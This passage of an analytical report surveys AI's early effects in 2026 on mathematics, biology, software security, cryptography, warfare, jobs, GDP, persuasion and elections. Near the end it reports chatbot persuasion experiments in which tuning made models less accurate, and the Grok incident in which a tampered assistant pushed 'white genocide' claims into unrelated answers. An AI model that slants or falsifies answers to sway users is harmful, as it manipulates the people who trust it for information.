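These dates span almost three years, although all four rows use the same threshold and a success rate of only 50%. They also apply only to work like the tasks METR and OpenAI measured. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to other kinds of work, including self-driving and using ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential growth from different starting levels. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold difference amounts to a gap of about two years if horizons double every 3.6 months, and almost four years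 if they double every seven months.

A one-month time horizon doesn't correspond to any particular event in society. A criminal who can attack hundreds of companies at once may do well with an agent that fails nine times in ten, while a hospital using the same model to plan treatment may need it to be right 99% of the time. To turn METR's trend into a date for either change, a forecaster would have to know what failure rate is acceptable, who bears the consequences of failures and how long adoption takes, which the graph doesn't show.

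## Observed effects on research, computer security and warfare

METR's graph doesn't show when society changes, but some changes have already happened. Each has three important dates: when an AI system could first do the work, when people began to rely on it, and when institutions changed their rules. All three fell within about 15 months in mathematics, whereas governments have discussed rules for warfare for 13 years and have only just agreed to start writing them.

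### A proof that took a day to check

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is a claim about the zeros of a particular function. If true, it tightly limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. In summer 2026 an Anthropic employee asked the company's model Claude to attempt a proof. Claude failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported on 10 August that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the known minimum share of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

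James Maynard, a Fields Medalist, saw "no pathway" from such methods to the hypothesis itself, according to TechSpot. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a full proof with Claude and released it 102 days after the August announcement. The proof doesn't show that Maynard was wrong about the particular methods he was judging, but anyone who had taken his remark as a forecast for AI in general would have been badly surprised.

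MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reported that the proof came as 17 million lines of code, with no paper to explain them. Alpöge had released it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every logical step. Andrew Sutherland of MIT began checking it the same day, using Claude to run the checks. All 175,187 modules had compiled by 16:43 UTC, according to the log in Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By 22:05, two independently written checking programs had accepted the full proof.

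The groups that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the result the next day. Their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks: that the hypothesis was stated correctly in Lean, that the code compiled, that it proved exactly that statement, and that several separate programs accepted the logic. By comparison, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres in 1998. A panel of referees spent about four years checking it and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales's team finished a computer-checked version in 2014.

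Understanding the proof will take longer than checking it. The Lean groups said they looked forward to work explaining its new ideas. A version of 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length, appeared five days later but is still far too long to read like an ordinary paper.

The practical effects have been small so far. Many theorems that mathematicians had proved by assuming the hypothesis now hold outright. For example, Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers was certain to be both fast and correct only if a generalised form of the hypothesis was true. Alpöge's release proves that form too, but since 2002 mathematicians have had another test that is guaranteed to be fast and correct.

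### A hypothesis that others had built on

The other large result of the autumn removed support for earlier theorems. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once, when each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), under which every method for solving 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 2^(*cn*), where *n* is the total number of statements and *c* is a fixed positive number.

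An internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October 2026, without human input, after producing 14 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text). Anthropic posted the result on 27 October in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), labelled as mostly written by AI and partly understood by humans. OpenAI had already announced its own refutation that week. Anthropic therefore had the capability for 11 days before it made the result public.

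People soon found simpler proofs. The theorist Lance Fortnow reported on 28 October, in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), that Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted one. A month later, Cook (2026) described an even simpler proof in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Researchers had used ETH to argue that looking for better methods for many other problems was pointless. One such problem is finding a group of *k* people who all know each other among *n* people. The obvious method takes roughly *n*^*k* steps, and if ETH were true, no method could do much better. That argument no longer holds, although its conclusion may still be true. Fortnow points out that the new algorithm doesn't help with some other famous problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of cities, because translating them into 3-SAT makes them too large.

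The new method is unlikely to speed up any real program soon. In OpenAI's version, the exponent is *n* multiplied by log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*), up to a constant. The method is an improvement only because that factor eventually shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, the factor is still about 0.97 when there are a million statements.

Two similar beliefs were disproved earlier in October. The first was that nobody can find three numbers that add up to zero in a list of *n* numbers in substantially fewer than *n*² steps. The second set a limit of *n*³ steps for finding all the shortest routes in a network of *n* points. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch published a two-year-old draft that called both conjectures widely believed and counted 15 to 20 problems tied to each. Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska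 Williams, working from a proof by an internal Anthropic model, reduced the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a list of a million numbers, the first improvement saves about 1% of the steps, if nothing else about the running time changes. The list would need about 10^376 numbers for the improvement to halve the work.

Within days, these results changed what theorists believe and what they work on, but they did not make computers faster for anyone else. They count as an early impact on a profession. A planner who took them as a sign that AI was about to transform logistics or software would be confusing the first date with the third.

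### How mathematicians responded

Mathematicians can adopt AI easily. Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used a ChatGPT subscription to solve a problem that had been open for 60 years, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. Professionals have also adopted AI quickly. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) examined 152 new papers from one week in September and found that 34.9% reported using AI for the mathematics itself, while 3.9% said they had used none. Another 55.9% had no statement about AI use, so the true share using it for the mathematics could be anywhere from 35% to 91%. The publisher Springer told one journal's editors that it would require such statements by the end of the year.

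Conferences changed their rules soon afterwards because they had deadlines to meet. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the previous two years. Its *Explaining the New Policies* predicted 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 and warned that AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now appear on at most five papers, and the organisers post every submission publicly with its authors' names. Authors also have to record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering the paper's technical merits.

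Even with these limits, STOC's public list reached 1,665 papers. The programme committee has 99 members, so if three members read each paper, each must read about 50 instead of 24. Nobody will know how well the rules worked until after the decisions in February 2027. FOCS, a sister conference, discussed changes at its meeting on 9 November and is collecting opinions until January through Rabani, Canetti and Servedio's *FOCS community survey*.

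Public protest came faster than new rules. In early September OpenAI announced its result on the Navier–Stokes equations. A mathematician quoted in Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov. A week later, 25 Fields medallists issued a declaration (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*). In the text, which Tao (2026) published as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accepted that AI can solve major problems but objected that companies treat such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a way to reach understanding. They also objected that companies rush out announcements without time to explain new methods or cite earlier work.

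More than 7,000 people signed within a week, but some mathematicians disagreed. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied that the meaning of mathematical understanding has always changed, and that some human proofs are already too long for one person to absorb. András Juhász of Oxford admitted that he fears for his job, but argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) against keeping problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working.

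The refutation of ETH partly supports both sides. Experts simplified the proof within days, so an AI proof can still lead to human understanding when the problem is famous enough, but there are not enough experts to do the same for 1,665 conference papers.

Nobody has settled who deserves the credit. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* reserves authorship for humans, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which Sloman (2026) covered in June in *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic did the same with its refutation of ETH. STOC's call for papers requires all listed authors to be human, so neither company could have submitted a paper there under its own name. Credit for earlier human work is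 also disputed. In November, five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof that a central theory in particle physics is mathematically well defined, but said the company had not properly credited the research it relied on.

### Slower results in biology and medicine

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted to edit genes. In early October, nobody yet knew what the system did. A computer can find a pattern in a DNA sequence, but to learn what the enzymes do, someone has to make them and test them in living cells.

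CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a team there had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them. A Lean checker can establish that a proof is correct regardless of its origin, but it can't show who had an idea first.

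The history of the original CRISPR gives some idea of the remaining steps and how long they can take. Japanese researchers noticed the unusual repeats in bacterial DNA in 1987, and experiments showed what they were for in 2007. Scientists turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012, and Britain approved the first treatment based on it in 2023. Even if AI had noticed the repeats in 21 hours, the treatment might still have taken decades.

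Drug trials show the same limit more directly. Insilico Medicine used AI to go from choosing a biological target for a lung disease to choosing a drug candidate in about 18 months, finishing in 2021. Xu, Ren and colleagues published the results of a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, more than four years after the company chose the candidate. Patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity on average, while those on a placebo lost some, but the trial was too small to establish that the drug works.

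AI may also have been better so far at designing safe drugs than at working out which ones will help patients. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* that 21 of 24 AI-discovered drugs had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the industry's usual rate. Only 4 of 10 had passed phase II, which tests whether a drug helps patients. That is about the usual rate, though ten drugs are too few to settle the matter.

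### AI research inside the companies

AI companies can use a new model before anyone else has access to it, without anyone's approval. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Two years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

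Spending on AI is a better measure of how much researchers rely on it than the share of code it writes, because a researcher who no longer types code still has to decide what to test and what the results mean. In November OpenAI reported that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That comes to $528,000 over 220 working days, although OpenAI presumably pays much less than list price for its own models. Even so, it has chosen to use computing power for research that it could sell to customers.

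Faster AI research is an unusual early impact because it can bring AGI closer, which leaves less time for slower changes, such as those in hospitals and schools, to come first. This seems to have already begun. METR estimated, though with uncertainty, that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI.

Until October 2026, most of the evidence about AI's role in AI research came from companies that benefit from seeming to be ahead. That month Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to that of its employees, and in November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with four organisations. These outsiders may publish what they find, but both companies can redact confidential information.

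### Software flaws and the burden of repairing them

Google announced in November 2024 that its Big Sleep project had found a previously unknown security flaw in SQLite, a database program that runs on billions of devices. The developers fixed it the same day. In a contest that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held in August 2025, the finalists' AI systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. In April 2026, 17 months after Google's announcement, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown flaws.

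Repairs are harder to speed up. Someone has to confirm that a flaw is real and write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and then every user has to install it. Many programs that other software depends on have only a few maintainers, some of them unpaid.

The delay in fixing flaws is dangerous because attackers will eventually have the same tools. In October Epoch AI estimated that freely downloadable models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in computer security. Suppose a company learns of 1,000 flaws and can fix 20 a week. After 28 weeks, when anyone can download a model capable of finding them, 440 would remain. To fix them all by then, the company would have to fix about 36 a week.

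Hurrying can also do harm. In mid-November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA) within a week. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the authorities and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage. But the director of national intelligence said that the NSA's outage was caused by patching flaws that AI had found. One of the first visible effects of AI's hacking skills may therefore have been a mistake by defenders.

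AI can also prevent some flaws from arising. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checked proofs of security properties for 123 widely available software libraries. Experts had earlier needed about 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of a single operating system. The two jobs aren't equivalent, because each proof covers only the properties that someone chose to specify. But this kind of defence, like mathematics, benefits from proofs being easy to check.

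### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet. They told the American government first and withheld the details, including the names of the algorithms. The companies said the public faced no immediate threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, agreed and confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

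People reacted before any known attack, which is an example of a negative delay, in which an expected capability has effects before anyone uses it. On 2 December the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption. Both companies brought their own move forward to the first half of 2027. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, although the *Financial Times* reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, an encryption standard common in online finance.

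Governments were lucky that a replacement already existed. The companies say the weaknesses don't affect the new American "post-quantum" standards. The US standards agency NIST began work on those in 2016, because it feared quantum computers would one day break the old methods, and published the first in August 2024. If AI had found the weaknesses in 2016, there would have been nothing to switch to. The switch is still slow, and NIST's draft timetable from 2024 gave organisations until 2035 to complete it.

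### Drones, targeting and the talks in Geneva

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. War has since made armies adopt AI much faster. In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so developers built software that steers the drone through the last part of its flight without that link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2025 that such software raised the share of attacks that reach their target from 10–20% to 70–80%. An army would then need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

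It is much harder to check whether a target was lawful than whether a drone reached it. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, that the army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Some officers said they had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it uses AI to identify militants and said its systems only help analysts cross-check information.

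International rules on autonomous weapons are far behind. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss these weapons under a UN convention on conventional arms, which requires consensus for decisions. On 21 November 2026 they agreed in Geneva to start developing rules and gave experts two years to write them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). They did not decide whether the rules will be binding. If the experts finish on time, the text will arrive 15 years after governments agreed to talk. The Pentagon wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027, before the text is due.

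### Why the delays differ

| Field | From capability to use | Change in rules |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 14 months, from the Olympiad gold medal to use in at least a third of sampled papers | STOC's rules in autumn 2026 |
| AI research | Two years or less, from a quarter of Google's code to most code at leading companies | Outside evaluators inside companies from October 2026 |
| Finding software flaws | 17 months, from one notable flaw to thousands | Faster replacement of old encryption from December 2026 |
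| Drug design | Over four years from a drug candidate to a small trial | Approval rules were in place long before |
| Military AI | About six years, from Project Maven to reported use in Gaza | Talks since 2013, with no agreed rules |

The starting points are partly a matter of choice, and the table leaves out slow effects that haven't happened yet. A medical tool that became possible in 2024 but needs eight years of trials will not appear in such a table until 2032. The average delay across all of AI's effects must therefore be longer than the average for these cases.

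The Riemann proof and the CRISPR-like system contrast because one was easier to check than the other. The same company's models helped to produce both within about two months. Strangers with computers could confirm the proof within a day, but the enzymes needed laboratory work that computing could not replace.

Finding software flaws has advanced faster than fixing them because repairs are harder to adopt. A security team can point a model at a program for the price of the computing time, but installing a repair may mean taking a hospital or a bank offline. Adoption is similarly easy for a mathematician, who needs only a subscription, and hard for a government that has to replace the encryption on millions of devices.

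People have the strongest incentive to adopt AI when they receive the benefit themselves. An AI company that speeds up its own research immediately gains an advantage over its rivals, and an army under attack has an even stronger motive. Mathematicians' motives are mixed because many fear what AI will do to their profession, but refusing to use it means competing with colleagues who do. By contrast, the maintainer of a free program gains little from spending a weekend on repairs that mainly protect other people.

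Regulation is the clearest difference between drones and drugs. Both have to work in the physical world, and both can kill innocent people if they fail. A drug company has to show a regulator that its product is safe and effective before selling it, while Ukrainian engineers can change a drone's software and send it to the front within weeks. It would have been a mistake to expect all physical uses of AI to come late, because they came late in medicine but not in war.

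## Observed effects on work, the economy and public debate

Mass unemployment, rapid economic growth and AI propaganda are among the most commonly predicted early impacts of AI, but none has been as visible as the changes in mathematics and computer security. A predicted effect that hasn't appeared may be small, late or missed by the usual statistics. Planners can mostly ignore an effect if it is small, but not if it is still coming or has already begun without showing up in the statistics.

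### Young workers in exposed jobs

Dario Amodei warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Sam Altman has said he expected more displacement by now than has occurred, as Fairlie and Wu (2026) note in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) provides the best-known evidence of an effect on employment. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, and sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could help with. In the most exposed group, which includes software developers and customer service staff, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6% between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers rose by 6% to 9%.

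Firms that employ many young programmers might have been shrinking for reasons other than AI, such as higher interest rates, so the economists controlled for changes that affected a whole firm at once. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI had still fallen 16% relative to that of young workers in the least exposed jobs.

The gap has grown since then. By June 2026, young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*). Employment of young people fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations, not 19%, and rose by about 10% in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs such as home health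 care.

The gap is also small compared with total employment. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that people aged 22 to 25 make up 7.4% of the workers in its ADP sample. If about 60% of them were in exposed occupations, the gap would equal roughly 0.9% of employment. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could easily miss it.

Employers seem to have hired fewer beginners rather than laid people off, and base pay has hardly changed. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI. In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they once gave to a colleague or contractor. This fits the pattern, since junior staff often get that kind of work.

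### Remote work as a rival explanation

People can do most AI-exposed jobs from home, so a study that measures only exposure to AI may actually be measuring the effect of remote work. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, tested this with 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. High exposure to either AI or remote work, taken alone, predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both in the same calculation, the effect of remote work remained and the effect of AI shrank sharply, often becoming indistinguishable from zero.

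Remote work plausibly gives firms a reason to prefer experienced staff, because beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, and both are harder at a distance. Firms and regions that advertised more remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors than similar ones that advertised fewer.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that their gap remains after they control for remote work. One study counts young people in work, while the other measures the junior share of new hires. The timing gives some support to AI as a cause, because the gap kept widening in 2026, long after the sudden move to remote work. But the gap shrinks when the economists account for education, and some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used. With the fullest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries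 dashboard* attributes the earlier part of the decline mostly to other causes.

If AI is responsible for the decline in junior jobs, firms that use it should be cutting those jobs more than firms that don't. The evidence on this conflicts. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found the same decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Chatbot users earned no more and worked no fewer hours than similar non-users, and the data rule out average effects larger than 2%. But in the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with those that did not.

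The Danish comparison has two weaknesses. About 40% of workers had used chatbots on the job even at workplaces that did nothing to promote them, so the two groups of workplaces differ less in chatbot use than in policy. The records also end in December 2024, before agents could do much work alone. The American study counts firms as adopters if they advertised for people to integrate AI into the business, which selects firms that are reorganising around it. Both results could be correct if ordinary chatbot use does not affect junior hiring but deeper reorganisation reduces it.

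Using newer data, Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026. They compared that summer with earlier ones because each year's graduates look for work at about the same time. The result held when they included people who wanted a job but were not actively looking. This is compatible with a gap in exposed occupations, because a graduate who fails to become a programmer and takes a job in a shop still counts as employed. But it is evidence against the idea that AI has already closed the labour market to beginners.

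So far, AI has had a small effect on total employment, and its effect on young workers is uncertain in both size and cause. The fall in junior hiring is at most the start of one of the waves of automation that Erdil and Barnett predicted.

### Growth from building data centres

AI can raise GDP in two ways that are easy to confuse. Companies' spending on chips and buildings adds to demand immediately, and people who use AI may produce more per hour. The spending is already very large. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) projects that American investment in AI data centres will average about 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country spent on canals, railways or electrification during those booms.

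The effect on GDP has been much smaller. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one without the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imports. After interest rates and the rest of the economy had adjusted, the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. The accompanying rise in share prices made people richer and more willing to spend, which brought the total to about 0.6% and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 points.

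Furman's estimates leave out productivity gains from AI. They would be the same even if the finished data centres turned out to be useless, as long as investors did not yet know it. The boom is therefore a poor guide to what AI can do, but it is still an early impact. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that price rises linked to AI, including for memory chips and software, were large enough to push up overall inflation.

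The boom could also end before AGI arrives. Five large technology companies will probably invest more than $800 billion in 2026. That is more than the cash their businesses generate, for the first time, so they increasingly rely on leases and borrowed money. In Furman's model, if the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year. That is well short of a recession, though Furman stresses that this is only one model.

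Official statistics also miss part of the gain, according to Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026). Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but foreign contractors make them and foreign companies build them into servers. For example, Nvidia might pay $10,000 to have a chip made and sell it abroad for $40,000, and an American data centre might then buy a server containing it for $50,000.

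| Entry in the accounts | What it should be | What the statistics record |
|---|---|---|
| American spending | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Exports | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Imports | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Addition to GDP | +$30,000 | $0 |

Nvidia added $30,000 of value in America, but the chip never ships from America, so customs officers don't record an export. Epoch AI estimates that this omission made American growth over the past year look about 0.3 percentage points lower than it was. If Nvidia's profits keep growing at the same pace, the error could approach two percentage points a year by the end of 2028.

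Furman's 0.3% and Epoch AI's 0.3 points are different quantities. The first is how much larger the measured economy has become, while the second is a single year's growth that nobody measured. Counting that growth would perhaps double AI investment's apparent contribution to GDP, although some of Nvidia's chips go to other countries. It would not show that AI makes its users more productive, because the uncounted money is what Nvidia earns by selling them equipment.

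### Productivity from using AI

American productivity growth picked up in 2025. Erik Brynjolfsson takes this as a sign that the gains from AI have begun, as Ma (2026) reported in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. Brynjolfsson explains the timing with a "J-curve", in which measured productivity is held down at first because firms are spending time and money on training and reorganisation, and the benefits come later.

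Others explain the pickup without AI. Carollo and colleagues think it mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, attributes it to slower growth in labour. Firms that stop hiring while their sales keep rising will report more output per worker for a time, whatever technology they use. Furman sees small signs of an AI effect but calls them debatable.

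Evidence from individual firms is more favourable. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) found that investment in AI raises a firm's productivity by helping it build up knowledge of how to run its own business. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that AI had spread widely but that most firms used it only lightly. Executives believed it had raised productivity by more than their firms' figures showed. The developers in METR's first trial similarly overestimated AI's effect on their own speed, so perceived gains are weak evidence. But if most firms use AI lightly, large gains at a few of them would barely affect the national figures. The effect on national productivity is probably still to come.

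Some of the benefit will never appear in GDP. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked people how much money they would accept to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated in 2025 that Americans had gained about $97 billion of value from it in the previous year beyond what they paid. Statisticians also struggle to account for improvements in quality. Marginal Revolution's *AI in gdp* (2026) summarises work by Korinek and McKelvey, who put American AI production at about $250 billion in 2025, less than 1% of GDP, but estimate that it grew by roughly 2,600% a year after adjusting for quality. A model that is 27 times as capable per dollar doesn't make its user 27 times better off, so the true gain lies at some unknown point between these figures.

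### Persuasion in experiments

Chatbots can change people's political opinions in experiments. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported three experiments in *Science* in December 2025, in which almost 77,000 British adults talked to one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o changed opinions about 41% more than a short message written by the same model. The most persuasive combination of techniques moved people by almost 16 points on average, and by 26 points if they had disagreed at the start.

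Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point to the models' persuasive effect. Extra training for persuasion had a much larger effect, as did telling the model to fill its answers with facts and evidence. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. About 40% of GPT-4o's original persuasive effect remained a month later.

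In a study published in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway voters during real election campaigns. Before the American presidential election of 2024, a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. One that argued for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland in 2025, the effects on opposing voters were around 10 points. The American effects were probably smaller because voters already knew the candidates well. Even so, 3.9 points was several times the usual effect of a television advertisement.

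### Why elections have changed less

Observers of real elections have found far less. Britain's Alan Turing Institute identified only 27 pieces of AI-generated content that went viral during the British, French and European elections of 2024, and saw no sign that they had changed a result. Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 political uses of AI from elections around the world that year and judged that half were not meant to deceive, such as a campaign's use of AI to translate a speech. For most of the deceptive ones, a forger could have made something similar cheaply without AI.

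Propagandists have adopted AI, but mainly to save labour. Morgan Wack and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025 that a website with links to Russia published more articles, on a wider range of subjects, after it started using an OpenAI model in September 2023. They also found that readers considered these articles as persuasive as the earlier ones. The site's operators could produce propaganda more cheaply, but they still had to find readers. Kokotajlo's prediction of powerful AI propaganda by 2026 seems to have failed partly for this reason.

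Experimenters pay people to take part in a conversation, whereas a campaign has to persuade them to start one. Suppose that a chatbot moves each person by 10 points, 40% of the effect survives until election day, and 5% of voters talk to it. The average change across the electorate is then

10 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.2 points

If half of all voters used the chatbot, the average change would be 2 points, enough to matter in a close election. The number of voters who use the chatbot therefore limits its effect more than the quality of its arguments does. An opponent with a similar chatbot could also cancel much of the effect.

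Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues estimated in 2025 that winning over one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, compared with about $100 by traditional methods, but that traditional methods are much easier to scale. In 2018, Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of traditional campaigning's average effect on whom Americans vote for in general elections is zero. A small effect of AI on elections may therefore reflect how hard voters are to persuade more than any limitation of AI.

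AI could still have affected the 2024 elections in ways that researchers missed. They can count viral fake videos, but they can't see private conversations, and people rarely know what changed their minds. The evidence makes a large effect on those elections unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about elections in which a large share of voters ask an AI assistant about politics.

### Chatbots as a source of information and advice

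More people are using generative AI to get information. In a six-country survey published by the Reuters Institute at Oxford in 2025, 24% of people had used it for this purpose in the past week, up from 11% a year earlier. Only 6% had used it to get news. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote in the week before the July 2024 election. A study by OpenAI and academic economists found that people looked for information in 24% of ChatGPT conversations by mid-2025, up from 14% a year earlier. Requests for practical advice made up nearly 30%.

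What people learn from chatbots varies in quality. The AI Security Institute randomly assigned people to research political topics with either a chatbot or an ordinary internet search, and both groups gained about the same amount of accurate knowledge. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 18 countries check more than 3,000 chatbot answers to questions about the news, and 45% had at least one significant problem, most often faulty or missing sources. The two findings are compatible, since a reader can learn the main facts correctly from an answer that cites the wrong newspaper.

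People have changed where they look for answers, which is a necessary step on Forethought's "epistemics first" path, but there is little evidence that they or their governments now make better decisions. AI and internet search produced equal results when compared, which suggests that people's habits have changed more than their understanding.

The change of habit still matters for persuasion, because it removes the problem of finding an audience. A company that runs a popular assistant can alter its answers to everyone at once. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange. They would have found it much harder to notice a slight slant in answers to questions about the subject.

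### AI as a political issue

Many Americans worry about AI, but few have considered it a leading political problem. In a Pew Research Center survey in June 2025, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. Yet at the end of 2025, fewer than 1% named technology as the country's most important problem.

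Politicians and companies have acted on AI regulation sooner than voters have. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. By then, investors and company leaders, including Greg Brockman, had put more than $100 million into a political group that opposes strict state regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Later governments will inherit both the state laws and an industry that spends heavily on elections.

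Local opposition to data centres may be a better sign of what moves voters. Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes, counted $98 billion of American projects that local opponents helped block or delay in the second quarter of 2025. That November, Georgia voters replaced two members of the commission that regulates electricity prices, after a campaign about rising bills in which data centres were an issue. These voters were mostly reacting to the cost and noise of AI's infrastructure, and very few were voting about AGI. A government that wanted to slow AI development could find allies among them, but they might support a law on electricity prices and not care about one on dangerous models. Yudkowsky raised this problem with plans that count on public alarm.

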